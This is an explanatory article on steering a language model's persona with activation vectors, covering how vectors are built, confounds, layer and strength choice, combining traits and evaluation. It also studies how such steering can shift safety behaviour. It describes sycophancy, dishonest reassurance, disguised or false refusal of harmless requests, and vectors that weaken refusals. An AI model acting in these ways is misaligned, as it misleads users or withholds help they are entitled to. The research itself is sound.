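# Steering a language model's persona and tone, and whether its safety behaviour changes too

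## What is persona steering, and how does style differ from safety behaviour?

Persona steering changes the character or tone of a language model's writing. An engineer adds a fixed list of numbers to the model's internal state while it runs, without changing the prompt or the trained weights. The aim is usually to change the model's style, for example to produce a warmer tutor, a drier narrator or a surly shopkeeper in a game. However, changing the style can sometimes change the model's behaviour too.

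A user might ask how to kill a Python process, which is a harmless question about stopping a program that has hung. A cheerful model might answer, "Happy to help! Run ps to find the process number, then kill followed by that number, and add -9 if it won't stop." A grudging model might answer, "If I must. ps for the number, kill and the number, -9 if it hangs on. You could have looked that up." These answers differ in style but give the same instructions. If the model instead said, "I can't help with killing," that would be a difference in what it does, because the user wouldn't get the instructions.

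The grudging answer counts as an answer, despite its tone, only because it is complete. If it had left out the kill command, it would have been a disguised refusal. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) uses the same rule in its instructions to human evaluators, which count a response as a refusal if it looks helpful but withholds the core of what the user wanted, or if it dwells on risks and never addresses the request.

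### Activations and directions

A language model works on tokens, pieces of text about the size of a short word or a syllable. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers, each of which revises it using the surrounding text. The list for a token at a given layer is called an activation. The model uses the activation at the last layer to compute a probability for every possible next token, then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

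Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) introduced an account, restated in a *Review* (2026), in which every layer reads from a running activation called the residual stream and adds its own output to it. If x is the stream before a layer and f(x) is what the layer computes, the stream afterwards is x + f(x). Later layers then read what earlier ones have written, and *Talking Heads* describes such channels between layers in two models. Steering is possible because a later layer reads only the running sum, so it processes a list of numbers that an engineer adds from outside in the same way as a layer's own output.

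An activation of several thousand numbers is a point in a space with that many dimensions. The point lies some distance along each of thousands of directions, as *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains, and training has tied many of those directions to features of the text. For example, in older models that gave each word a single list of numbers, the step from "king" to "queen" was roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman", which suggested a direction for gender. If grumpiness also has a direction, the engineer can add it to the activations, which should make the writing grumpier.

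Researchers compare two directions using cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors align. It is the dot product of the vectors divided by the product of their lengths. Vectors pointing the same way score 1, vectors at right angles score 0, and opposite vectors score -1. A score near 0 is weak evidence that two traits are unrelated, because random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are also almost at right angles.

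The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that features are directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) separates the strong claim that all features are linear directions from the weak claim that some are. The strong claim has counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle, while the weak claim is hard to refute. The survey concludes that such claims are definite only when they specify the model, the place in it, the definition of the feature and the dataset. "The grumpiness direction" is therefore shorthand for a direction in one model at one layer, obtained from one set of examples. Steering can still work because it needs only enough approximate linear structure for a push along a direction to have a predictable effect, as Ostermann, Gurgurov et al. (2026) argue in *From Weights to Activations*.

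Steering, then, means changing activations while the model runs, in order to change what it writes. A steering vector is a direction in activation space that the engineer adds to the residual stream to shift behaviour. With h for the activation at the chosen layer and v for the vector, the operation is

h′ = h + λv

where λ is the steering strength, the number that multiplies the vector before the addition. At λ = 0 the model is its old self, and a negative λ pushes the other way. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) applies this formula at every token position, while *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) applies it at each step of generation.

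The simplest steering vector comes from a contrast pair, two texts or prompts that ideally differ only in the desired trait. The tutorial *Implementing activation steering* subtracts the activation for "Hate" from the activation for "Love". Adding the difference while the model processes "I hate the world" moves the internal representation towards "I love the world". A persona vector is a steering vector meant to produce a character trait or role. Researchers make one in a similar way from whole responses, comparing activations when the model shows the trait with activations when it does not.

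A persona vector is applied to a model that already has a persona. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model first learns to continue text of every kind, and so to write as many different characters. Further training then teaches it to play one of them, a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. This default assistant persona is the character a chat model shows when nobody gives it another role. Its habits of refusing and of telling the truth are already in place before the vector is applied.

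### Prompting, fine-tuning and steering

Steering is an alternative to two more familiar ways of giving a model a character, which are writing an instruction in the prompt and fine-tuning, or training the model further on examples. Ostermann and colleagues picture the model's possible behaviour as a landscape where fine-tuning reshapes the ground, prompting picks the starting point, and steering deflects the path.

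| | Prompting | Fine-tuning | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it changes | The text the model reads | The weights, or small modules added to them | The activations, while the model runs |
| Access it needs | A text box | The weights, or a provider that offers training | The activations at the chosen layer |
| How to undo it | Delete the instruction | Return to a saved copy, or detach the module | Stop adding the vector |

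Prompting requires almost no resources, and *On representation steering* (2025) advises researchers to always start with a prompt as the baseline, but its results are sensitive to wording. Fine-tuning makes a lasting change, but it requires data and computation and may unintentionally disrupt other abilities. Steering needs much less data than fine-tuning and leaves the model's parameters unchanged, an advantage that *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* highlights. In practice, the engineer attaches a hook, a piece of code that runs whenever a given layer finishes, and removes it to restore the original model. Someone who can only access a model through a chat window cannot do this.

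Steering is closer to editing weights than the table suggests. Some parts of a model compute σ(Wh + b), where W is a matrix of weights, b is a list of constants called the bias, and σ is a fixed function. Adding v to h gives σ(W(h + v) + b), which equals σ(Wh + (Wv + b)). An engineer could therefore make the steering permanent by saving Wv + b as the new bias in the model file. *Implementing activation steering* describes this equivalence and notes that it does not generally hold for the residual stream.

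Ostermann and colleagues rate prompting, detachable modules and steering as reversible, and full fine-tuning as irreversible. They also rate steering well on specificity, meaning how far a method changes the target without changing anything else. However, they call their ratings "indicative rather than definitive", and the first open problem they list is that steering towards one attribute may change others. Reversibility doesn't prevent such side effects, since a vector that weakens a model's refusals does so for as long as it is on, even if an engineer can switch it off quickly.

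### Two kinds of change

Style is how a model says something, including its tone, register, warmth and format. Safety behaviour is what a model does where harm or deception is at stake, and the two forms relevant here are refusal and honesty. Developers' rulebooks draw a similar line. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* puts the reasons for refusing a request under "Stay in bounds", the warm and empathetic default voice under "Be approachable", and formatting under "Use appropriate style". But these categories may not correspond to separate directions in a model's network. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) uses the same automated procedure to produce vectors for politeness and humour, which look like style, and for sycophancy and "evil", which do not, and the procedure does not distinguish stylistic traits from others.

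A refusal can be right or wrong, so refusal needs two measures. The unsafe-answer rate, which papers often call the attack success rate, is the share of harmful requests that get an unsafe answer. False refusal means declining a harmless request. It tends to happen when a harmless request looks like a harmful one. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a request about killing a Python process, which contains both "kill" and the name of an animal. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* describes a shopkeeper who asks about common shoplifting methods in order to watch for them, and lists a flat refusal as the wrong response. Researchers usually have another language model, called a judge model, score such answers.

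Either measure is misleading on its own. A model that refuses every request has an unsafe-answer rate of zero but is useless. Askell and Carlsmith write in *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of the character it wants for its Claude models, that unhelpfulness is never "trivially safe". People will also disagree about the right response to some requests. *Blind Refusal* (2026) concerns users who want to get round unjust or absurd rules. They are asking for help with rule-breaking, so their requests are not harmless in the shopkeeper's sense, but refusing may still be a mistake.

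*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes honesty from accuracy. A model lies when it states something that differs from what it believes, intending someone to take the statement as true. It is inaccurate when its belief is false. A model that consistently gives the wrong year for a battle is honest but inaccurate. A model is dishonest, though accurate, if it gives the right year when asked neutrally but another year when a user's essay depends on it.

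Ren and colleagues use "belief" to mean the answer a model gives consistently when nobody presses it to lie. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) acknowledges that honesty has no operational definition when researchers have no insight into what a model assesses to be true. Researchers can instead ask only whether its statements are true. *Truthful AI* (2021) therefore distinguishes an honest system, which avoids asserting what it does not believe, from a truthful one, which mostly avoids stating falsehoods. The MASK definition also leaves a gap that matters for tone, because the benchmark counts explicit falsehoods but ignores true information that a model withholds.

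Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. In an example from *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025), a user claims that 18 − 12 = 5. If the model repeats 5 when it would otherwise have answered 6, that is sycophantic agreement and also a failure of honesty. If the model calls the user fantastic, that is sycophantic praise, whether or not it also gives the right answer. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) points out that a model can do either without the other. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) separates substantive sycophancy, in which the model's judgement shifts with the user's, from social sycophancy, in which the model validates and compliments the user but its judgement may stay the same. A vector for warmth could thus raise a social sycophancy score and leave every factual answer unchanged, which an evaluator who reported only a combined score would miss.

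### Where the boundary blurs

Warmth changes how a model corrects a user, and past some point it changes whether the model corrects them at all. If a user answers 5 to a subtraction problem whose answer is 6, "Good try, you're only one off. It's 6" is warm and honest. "You're clearly getting the hang of this, and subtraction trips everyone up!" is also warm and may contain no false statement, but the user goes on believing the answer is 5. *ELEPHANT* (2025) counts indirect language among the ways a model protects a user's "face", the positive self-image a person tries to maintain in conversation, so on that account a feature of tone can itself be a form of sycophancy. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) places the failure at the boundary between social alignment and epistemic integrity, which fits this example because reassurance has replaced the correct answer.

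A persona's character raises a similar problem for refusal. A devoted butler is deferential partly because he does as his employer asks. A designer who wants that voice is therefore also asking for some readiness to comply, which works against refusing harmful requests. A reluctant persona has the opposite problem, because it tends to refuse requests that it should grumble about but fulfil.

Such a change can be an implied effect, which follows from what the persona means, or an unintended side effect, which occurs because the vector also encodes something outside the persona. A rough test is to imagine a human actor working only from the written description. An actor playing the butler might well be too obliging, so that effect is implied. If the butler vector also made the model worse at arithmetic, nothing in the description would explain it. The vector's direction might overlap with another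 one, which is the entanglement that Ostermann and colleagues warn of, or the contrast pairs might have differed in more than deference. Better contrast pairs may remove a side effect. They may make an implied effect stronger, because a purer butler vector may produce an even more compliant butler, and the designer then has to change the persona or protect refusal by other means.

The test doesn't resolve every case. Askell and Carlsmith suggest that a model trained always to recommend professional help, even when this doesn't help the person, might generalise to being the kind of entity that cares more about covering itself than about the person. Their example is about training, but steering a model towards a character also raises the question of what other traits belong to that character. Grumpy characters in fiction often refuse to help, and a dictionary definition doesn't settle whether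 refusing is part of what "grumpy" means or only a convention of the genre. Before building the steering vector, the designer can decide this by writing down how the persona treats a harmless request, a harmful request and a user who is wrong. Any departure from that description then counts as a fault.

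## How is a persona vector made and applied?

Anthropic's automated pipeline starts from a short written description of the trait. Language models write the prompts and questions, and simple arithmetic turns the resulting activations into a vector. The researchers tested the pipeline on two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They focused mostly on evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up information), but also tested politeness, apathy, humour and optimism.

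### From a description to a vector

Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, used the same pipeline to make ten vectors, one for each end of the Big Five personality dimensions (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). To make a vector for humour, for example, a strong language model would read a description of the trait and write five pairs of system prompts, the instructions a chat model receives before a conversation. One prompt in each pair would call for jokes and the other for plain, serious answers. The same model would also write a scoring guide for a judge model and forty questions that give the trait a chance to appear, such as how to descale a kettle. Twenty of the questions are for making the vector and the other twenty are for testing it.

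The model the engineer wants to steer then answers the first twenty questions under both kinds of prompt. One answer for each question and prompt would give 100 joking answers and 100 serious ones. The judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how strongly it shows the trait, so the engineer can discard answers that were meant to be joking but contain no joke.

The engineer also records the model's activations for each answer. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, who applied the method to 53 traits, average the activations over all the tokens of an answer, then over all the answers on each side, and subtract:

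v = (mean of h over answers with the trait) − (mean of h over answers without it)

Here h is the average activation for one answer at a given layer. Suppose a model's activations had only two numbers, the first rising with humour and the second with the length of the answer. Two joking answers with activations (4, 1) and (6, 3) average (5, 2), and two serious ones with (1, 2) and (3, 2) average (2, 2). The vector is the difference between these averages, (3, 0). Its second number is 0 because the joking and serious answers were equally long on average. Adding this vector at a steering strength of 0.5 would change an activation of (2, 5) to (3.5, 5).

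The pipeline doesn't need an especially capable model to write the prompts. When Feng and colleagues replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a model of about one billion parameters, the resulting vectors scored 8.93 on a personality benchmark, compared with 9.60 for the vectors made with Claude and 9.61 for a fine-tuned model. However, the model being steered must comply when prompted to act out the trait. Zeng and colleagues couldn't make a vector for evil from OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b in this way because it refused to write the evil answers needed for one side of the subtraction.

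### Vectors from multiple-choice questions and labelled texts

Earlier researchers obtained vectors from material that already existed or that was easier to control. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, used multiple-choice questions with two answers, A and B. One question asks the model whether it consents to a change that would make it speak in more slang. The researchers appended each letter in turn to the same question, recorded the activation at the letter, and averaged the differences over the whole dataset:

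v = mean of [h(question + wanted letter) − h(question + other letter)]

The two prompts in such a pair differ only in their last token, so the topic and wording of the question cancel out, whereas two answers from the persona pipeline may differ in every word.

Panickssery and colleagues made vectors for seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). In the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat, adding the corrigibility vector at strength 1 raised the average probability of the corrigible answer on multiple-choice questions from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. The sycophancy vector had little effect on the same kind of test. Adding it moved the probability of the sycophantic answer from 0.63 to 0.60. But the vector did change free-text answers in the expected direction. When asked about eating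 only dessert, the 7-billion-parameter version endorsed the idea with the vector added and advised against it with the vector subtracted. This is some evidence that the vectors capture more than a preference for certain answer letters.

Konen, Jentzsch and colleagues (2024), in *Style Vectors for Steering Generative Large Language Models*, made vectors from texts that people had written and sorted by style: positive and negative restaurant reviews, Reddit comments labelled with one of six emotions, and lines of Shakespeare paired with modern versions. The vector for joy, for example, was the average activation for joyful comments minus the average for all the other comments. The model, Alpaca-7B, only read these texts, so the method assumes that a model's activations when it reads a style resemble those it needs to write in that style.

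The same study compared this method with an older one, which learned a separate vector for each sentence through up to 400 rounds of optimisation. The older method took 150 hours for each of two datasets. Recording the activations took at most 8 hours for any dataset, and the resulting vectors steered sentiment more strongly. Neither method noticeably changed the answers to 50 factual questions, such as who painted the Mona Lisa, because those answers are mostly neutral whatever the style. Questions that invite an opinion or a description are therefore better for testing these vectors.

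| | Persona pipeline | Multiple-choice pairs | Labelled texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | The model's own answers under opposing prompts | The same question with two answer letters | Sentences that people wrote |
| Activations used | Average over each answer | The answer letter only | Average over the texts in each class |
| Differences to watch for | Length, missing content, traces of the prompt | The letter itself | Topic |

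### How confounds enter the vector

Subtraction removes only what the two sides have in common, so any systematic difference besides the intended trait, called a confound, also ends up in the vector. Suppose the joking answers in the two-number example were also longer, and averaged (5, 4) while the serious ones still averaged (2, 2). The vector would then be (3, 2), and adding it would make answers longer as well as funnier.

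Collecting more answers doesn't solve this problem. If a is the direction for the trait and b the direction for the confound, the vector is roughly

v = (difference in trait) × a + (difference in confound) × b + noise

The noise comes from chance differences between answers. It shrinks with the square root of the number of answers, so 100 answers per side leave about a tenth as much noise as one per side. The confound term stays the same size because every new batch has the same imbalance.

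A vector made from multiple-choice pairs can encode the answer's letter as well as the persona, but making A and B the wanted answer equally often removes this confound. Panickssery and colleagues found that the activations always separated by whether the last token was A or B, which they call letter clustering. If A is the wanted answer in a proportion p of the questions, the letter contributes (2p − 1) times the difference between the activations for A and for B. At p = 1 the vector contains that whole difference and would push the model towards answering A. At p = 0.6 it contains a fifth of the difference, and at p = 0.5 it contains none.

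Free text is harder to balance in this way. Unhappy restaurant reviews probably mention slow service more often than happy ones do, so a vector for negativity may also carry some of that topic. The lines of Shakespeare avoid this problem because each has a modern version with much the same meaning. The emotion vectors have a different problem. Joy is the only clearly pleasant emotion of the six, the others being sadness, fear, anger, disgust and surprise, so subtracting the average of the others from joy probably gives a direction for pleasantness in general.

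Some confounds in the persona pipeline come from the system prompts. A prompt that asks for "a grumpy old mechanic" differs from one that asks for a polite assistant in age and occupation as well as mood. Writing five pairs of prompts helps if the mechanic appears in only one of them, but not if every grumpy prompt describes an old man. The prompt also stays in the model's context while it writes, so even activations taken only from the answer may contain traces of the instruction to play a part.

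The answers can also introduce confounds. An apathetic answer about descaling a kettle may leave out half the steps, and a rude one may refuse to help. If many answers on one side of the contrast do this, the vector will contain withholding or refusal as well as tone. A judge that scores only apathy or rudeness won't filter these answers out, and may even score them highest. The engineer can have the judge score completeness separately and keep only the answers that are both in character and complete.

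Researchers can also check a finished vector against controls, such as a random vector of the same magnitude or one made after shuffling the labels on the two sides. If the random vector changes the trait score as much as the real one, the effect comes from disturbing the model and has little to do with the trait. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they ran neither control. These controls wouldn't reveal that a humour vector also encodes answer length, because random and shuffled vectors encode neither. Researchers have to measure the length of the steered answers to find that out.

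### Choosing the layer, the tokens and the strength

The pipeline produces a vector for every layer, and the engineer usually adds only one of them. Whether steering works at all can depend on which layer the engineer chooses. Feng and colleagues tested five layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at strength 1. Their vector for carelessness produced a trait score of 84.4 at layer 20, but only 15.6 at layer 15 and 17.5 at layer 25. Layer 20 worked best for eight of the ten traits. The researchers tried only every fifth layer, so a layer in between may work even better.

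Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, explain why the middle layers tend to work best. Early layers mostly process syntax and individual tokens, while the last few mainly determine the next token. The best layer varies between models. Zeng and colleagues most often found it at layer 20 in Qwen3-8B and layer 15 in gpt-oss-20b.

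Finding the layer by trial is slow, because the model has to write a new set of answers for each combination of layer and strength. This search took Zeng and colleagues between 3 and 13 hours per trait on a single graphics processor. Hoppe and colleagues instead choose the layer with the highest Fisher ratio, which requires only stored activations:

Fisher ratio = (μ₊ − μ₋)² / (σ₊² + σ₋²)

The researchers measure how far each example lies along the candidate vector. The μ terms are the averages for the two sides and the σ² terms are their variances, so the ratio is high when the averages are far apart relative to the spread within each side. When the researchers steered at random layers instead, text quality fell about as much, but the traits hardly moved in the intended direction.

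However, a layer where a trait is easy to detect isn't necessarily a good one for steering. Konen and colleagues could distinguish positive from negative reviews with high accuracy at layer 3 and above, but found that steering worked best at layers 18 to 20. It is therefore safer to use the Fisher ratio to shorten the list of layers and then test the remaining ones by steering.

The engineer must also decide at which tokens to add the vector. Hoppe and colleagues add it at each token the model generates, which keeps the trait from fading in a long answer. Panickssery and colleagues add it at every position after the user's prompt, whereas an earlier method they describe added it only at the first token. Adding the vector while the model reads the prompt as well changes the model's representation of the request in addition to the wording of the reply. This could affect refusal, which depends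 on how the model interprets the request.

Papers also differ in whether they normalise the vector, which means dividing it by its own length so that the result has length 1. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) defines both versions, and Hoppe and colleagues use the normalised one to keep the size of the push consistent across layers and models. Without normalisation, a strength of 1 moves the average serious activation exactly to the average joking one, because v is the joking average minus the serious one, and a strength of 2 moves it twice as far. With normalisation, a strength of 2 always means a push of length 2. If the original vector had length 10, the same strength would push ten times as far without normalisation, so readers can't simply copy a strength from one paper into another setup.

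The effect of increasing the strength depends on the trait. Feng and colleagues obtained these scores, out of 100, on the questions they had set aside for testing:

| Trait | Strength −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| Nervous | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
| Dependable | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |

The dependable vector had almost no room to raise a score that was already 93.5. Feng and colleagues attribute the weak response to the self-interested vector to safety training. The vector might also be poor, since a model that barely acts selfishly when told to would give the pipeline few selfish responses to build it from.

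Zeng and colleagues included four traits similar to those Anthropic tried beyond its main three. Impoliteness was among the five traits that steering raised most in Qwen3-8B. Steering raised gpt-oss-20b's optimism score by only about 10 points, but that score was already 76 without steering. A trait that the default assistant persona already shows may need no vector, so engineers should measure that persona first.

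Steering too strongly damages the writing. Konen and colleagues sometimes got nonsensical text, and Panickssery and colleagues limited the steering strength after text quality fell. To set an upper limit, Hoppe and colleagues look for the strength that most affects the trait while raising perplexity by less than 50% and lowering the score on a text-quality benchmark by less than 25%. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and it tends to rise as the writing becomes incoherent. These limits are generous, so text produced within them may still be noticeably worse than the unsteered model's.

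The evidence on whether steering reduces general ability is mixed. Anthropic found that subtracting a vector to suppress an unwanted trait could lower scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, while Panickssery and colleagues found no significant effect. Feng and colleagues also report almost no loss, as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 0.70 with their system and 0.71 without it. However, their system let the model choose its own steering strengths before each reply, and on MMLU it chose values near zero. Their result is therefore little evidence of how a persona kept at full strength would affect scores.

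### Monitoring and training with persona vectors

A persona vector can also measure a trait without changing it. The dot product of an activation with the normalised vector gives the activation's position along that direction. When Anthropic's researchers varied the system prompt, the reading along the evil vector rose before the model began an evil response, so it predicted the persona the model was about to adopt. An engineer steering for humour could use a sycophancy vector in this way to check whether the model is also becoming more sycophantic.

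The researchers also used the vectors to find training data that should push a model furthest towards a trait. They picked out conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real chats, and trained models on them. These models did show more of the trait, even when another language model had first filtered out the obvious examples. Some requests for romantic or sexual roleplay, for instance, activated the sycophancy vector. So training data for a character can carry a safety-relevant trait that a person reading the data would miss.

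Anthropic also used the vectors to steer models during training, a method it calls preventative steering. The researchers first fine-tuned models on flawed data, such as wrong answers to maths problems, and found that the models became more evil, sycophantic and prone to hallucination in general. Subtracting the persona vectors afterwards reversed much of this but reduced the models' general ability, as described above. The researchers then tried adding the vector for the unwanted trait while the model trained on the flawed data.

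Preventative steering adds the vector for an unwanted trait, such as evil, during training so that the model learns less of the trait. Ordinary training changes the weights until the model's outputs fit the data, and shifting the activations towards evil is one way to improve the fit. If the added vector already supplies that shift, training changes the weights less to produce it. The engineer removes the vector after training, which removes the shift too. In Anthropic's experiments, this limited the unwanted traits with little or no loss on MMLU. Unlike ordinary steering, preventative steering affects the model's final weights, so an engineer can't undo it by switching off a vector.

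### Combining traits

A persona usually needs more than one trait, and the obvious way to combine two is to add both vectors:

h′ = h + λ₁v₁ + λ₂v₂

Feng and colleagues found that this worked in simple cases. Adding the outgoing and compassionate vectors gave high scores for both extraversion and agreeableness, while subtracting the compassionate vector from the outgoing one kept extraversion high and lowered agreeableness. Subtracting the solitary vector from the outgoing one raised extraversion more than the outgoing vector alone. Vectors for opposite traits have a strongly negative cosine similarity, so subtracting the solitary vector is much like adding the outgoing one again.

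Adding two vectors can also push the activation too far. For two normalised vectors with cosine similarity c, each added at strength λ, the combined push has length λ√(2 + 2c). Suppose that warmth and humour each work well at strength 4, and that c is 0.5. Their sum pushes the activation by about 6.9 units, well beyond the 4 that the engineer tested. The push along the warmth direction alone is 4 + 0.5 × 4 = 6, because the humour vector also contains some warmth. Lowering each strength to about 2.3 would bring the total back to 4. Even two vectors at right angles, each added at strength 4, give a combined push of about 5.7.

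Zeng and colleagues tested all 171 pairs of 19 general traits in Qwen3-8B, adding both vectors at the maximum strength from their single-trait tests. Both traits stayed strong in 64 pairs. In 67 pairs, one trait stayed strong while the other lost more than 20 points compared with its best score alone, and in the remaining 40, both lost that much. Both traits lost that much only when neither was part of the model's default behaviour. Pairs that included a default trait also received two vectors at full strength, so the number of vectors can't be the whole explanation. Zeng and colleagues didn't repeat the test at lower strengths, and some of the 40 pairs might have worked that way.

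Hoppe and colleagues see a further problem with making each vector from the unsteered model, because the first vector has already changed the activations by the time the second acts. They therefore make the vectors in sequence. They first train a probe, a simple classifier that distinguishes, say, high from low extraversion in the activations, and use its weights as the first steering vector. They then record activations for the second trait, some without steering and some with the first vector added at random strengths, and train the second probe on both. Because the first vector's strength is random, it doesn't help predict the second trait, so the probe learns to ignore it. This sharply reduces the cosine similarities between the vectors.

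They tested the method on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a persona that was meant to be more extraverted, more neurotic and less agreeable. A judge model scored each trait from 1 to 5:

| | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Agreeableness | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 | 9.95 |
| Probes trained separately | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 | 27.16 |
| Probes trained in sequence | 4.20 | 4.1 | 2.62 | 14.54 |

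Training in sequence was clearly better here, although perplexity still rose by 46%, close to the 50% limit. The scores come from short sentences the model wrote about itself in response to a personality questionnaire, so they don't show that the model would be quarrelsome when helping someone with a task. Feng and colleagues rewrote the same questionnaire as scenarios because a model's description of itself often differs from its behaviour.

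The poor result for separately trained probes may also be due more to the probes than to adding vectors. *The Steerable Self*, a comparison of steering methods in small Llama models, found that activation addition changed Big Five traits most consistently in both directions, while steering with probes was unreliable. A probe learns whatever best separates two sets of examples, which may not be a direction that changes the model's writing. This might be why Feng and colleagues succeeded with plain sums of average differences, although they report results for two vectors at a time, whereas Hoppe and colleagues combined three.

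Steering one personality trait can change others, even after the trait vectors are made independent of each other. Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, steered Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct towards and away from each Big Five trait and measured the difference on a scale of 1 to 5. In the Llama model, steering openness changed openness by 3.1 points and neuroticism by 3.5 in the opposite direction. The researchers then adjusted the five vectors to be at right angles to each other. Steering openness still changed neuroticism by 3.0 points, compared with 2.9 for openness itself. In the Ministral model, the neuroticism vector affected extraversion more than neuroticism, both before and after the adjustment.

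Bhandari and colleagues suggest that models learn these links from text in which the traits occur together. Some of the change may be implied by the persona, since a human actor asked to play a curious, open-minded person might also seem calm. Some could also come from the judge model, if it rates answers as less anxious just because they sound open. Whatever the cause, an engineer can't predict a vector's side effects from cosine similarities alone, and has to score the steered answers for other traits too.

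Forcing the vectors apart may also make the writing less fluent. Fluency scores for extraversion fell from 4.9 to 3.8 when steering towards the trait and from 4.3 to 3.6 when steering away from it, but the higher scores come from the group's earlier paper and may not be perfectly comparable. Bhandari and colleagues conclude that the adjustment removes shared components needed for fluent writing.

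## How well does steering change tone and character?

Steering can change a model's tone enough for ordinary readers to notice. In one direct comparison, steering got a model to express broad personality traits about as well as prompting did, but it was much worse at getting the model to play specific characters. Strong steering also makes the writing less coherent, and a steered model can sound as though it has a trait without acting on it.

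### How researchers measure a persona

Researchers usually measure changes in tone and character with a judge model's score from 0 to 100, as in the persona pipeline. *Persona Dosing* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) averages all the scores the judge might have given, weighted by their probability. If the judge gave 80 a probability of 0.7 and 60 a probability of 0.3, the answer would score 74. The judge also rates each answer's coherence separately, so that a jumble of half-finished jokes doesn't count as a success for a humour vector.

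A judge may reward exaggeration. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, warn that its scores may reflect how easy a trait is to detect rather than how well the model expresses it. For example, a grumpy shopkeeper who insults the customer in every line might outscore one who makes a single dry remark. They treat refusals as missing scores. If these include refusals by the steered model, a vector could make the model refuse more often without lowering its trait score.

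Coherence scores measure whether an answer is intelligible, not whether it is true or safe. When Jin and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B towards hallucination, its answers contained many invented facts (the trait score reached 98.7) but remained easy to follow (average coherence stayed at 75 or above).

Human readers are the obvious check on a judge model, but they often disagree with each other. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) collected more than 7,000 ratings from 190 people, in what they describe as the first human evaluation of activation steering. Each person read 48 texts and rated them from 0 to 7 for six emotions and for comprehensibility. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and close to 0 when they agree little. For five of the emotions,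 it was only 0.24 to 0.43 for single raters but 0.71 to 0.87 for the average of ten, so the averages are much more reliable than one reader's ratings. For surprise, even the average of ten raters reached only 0.28.

Diallo and colleagues also ran the texts through an automatic emotion classifier. Its scores rose with steering strength much as the average human ratings did, with a correlation of 0.99 for disgust and 0.76 for anger. But each correlation is based on only eight averages, one per steering strength, so it doesn't show that the classifier could replace a reader on individual texts. When the researchers steered towards anger, readers noticed more anger, whereas the classifier mostly detected disgust.

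In a personality questionnaire, the model describes itself. Hoppe and colleagues used a questionnaire with 44 items. Frising and Balcells (2025) used one with 50 in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, including "I am the life of the party." Questionnaires are easy to score and allow comparisons with people, but a model's description of itself may not match its behaviour.

A forced choice, in which the model must pick from a fixed list, can make a weak effect look strong. If the model is almost undecided between two options, slight steering can flip its answer but might barely change an essay. Open-ended writing is closer to how people use a persona, but it is harder to score. Some researchers therefore combine measures. *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs* (2026) uses a numerical comparison of meaning, a model's classifications and human judgement, and finds detectable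 shifts in most of the Big Five traits.

### What happens as the strength rises

As the strength rises, steering usually has little effect at first, then brings out the trait, and finally damages the text. The ratings from Diallo and colleagues show this well because they cover eight strengths. The researchers steered a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters while it responded to 19 prompts, such as a request to describe a typical day for a family in the 1980s. They added a vector at every layer, which is probably why such small strengths were enough. These are the average ratings, out of 7, for two of the emotions:

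| Strength | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disgust vector: disgust | 0.75 | 0.78 | 1.32 | 1.98 | 3.21 | 4.54 | 4.60 | 4.86 |
| Disgust vector: comprehensibility | 5.83 | 5.86 | 5.87 | 5.70 | 4.97 | 4.66 | 3.47 | 2.77 |
| Fear vector: fear | 0.85 | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.17 | 2.53 | 4.03 | 4.50 | 4.80 |
| Fear vector: comprehensibility | 5.79 | 5.78 | 5.84 | 5.69 | 5.43 | 5.22 | 4.90 | 4.11 |

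The disgust vector made almost no difference at a strength of 0.05. The disgust rating rose fastest between 0.15 and 0.25, when comprehensibility had already begun to fall. Between 0.25 and 0.35, the disgust rating rose only another 0.32 points, while comprehensibility fell by 1.89.

Diallo and colleagues find that a steering strength of about 0.15 amplifies the emotion and keeps the text clear. At that strength, though, disgust and fear had risen only about a third as much as they did at 0.35. A designer could use 0.15 for a mildly uneasy narrator, but steering strongly enough for a terrified one would make the text somewhat less clear.

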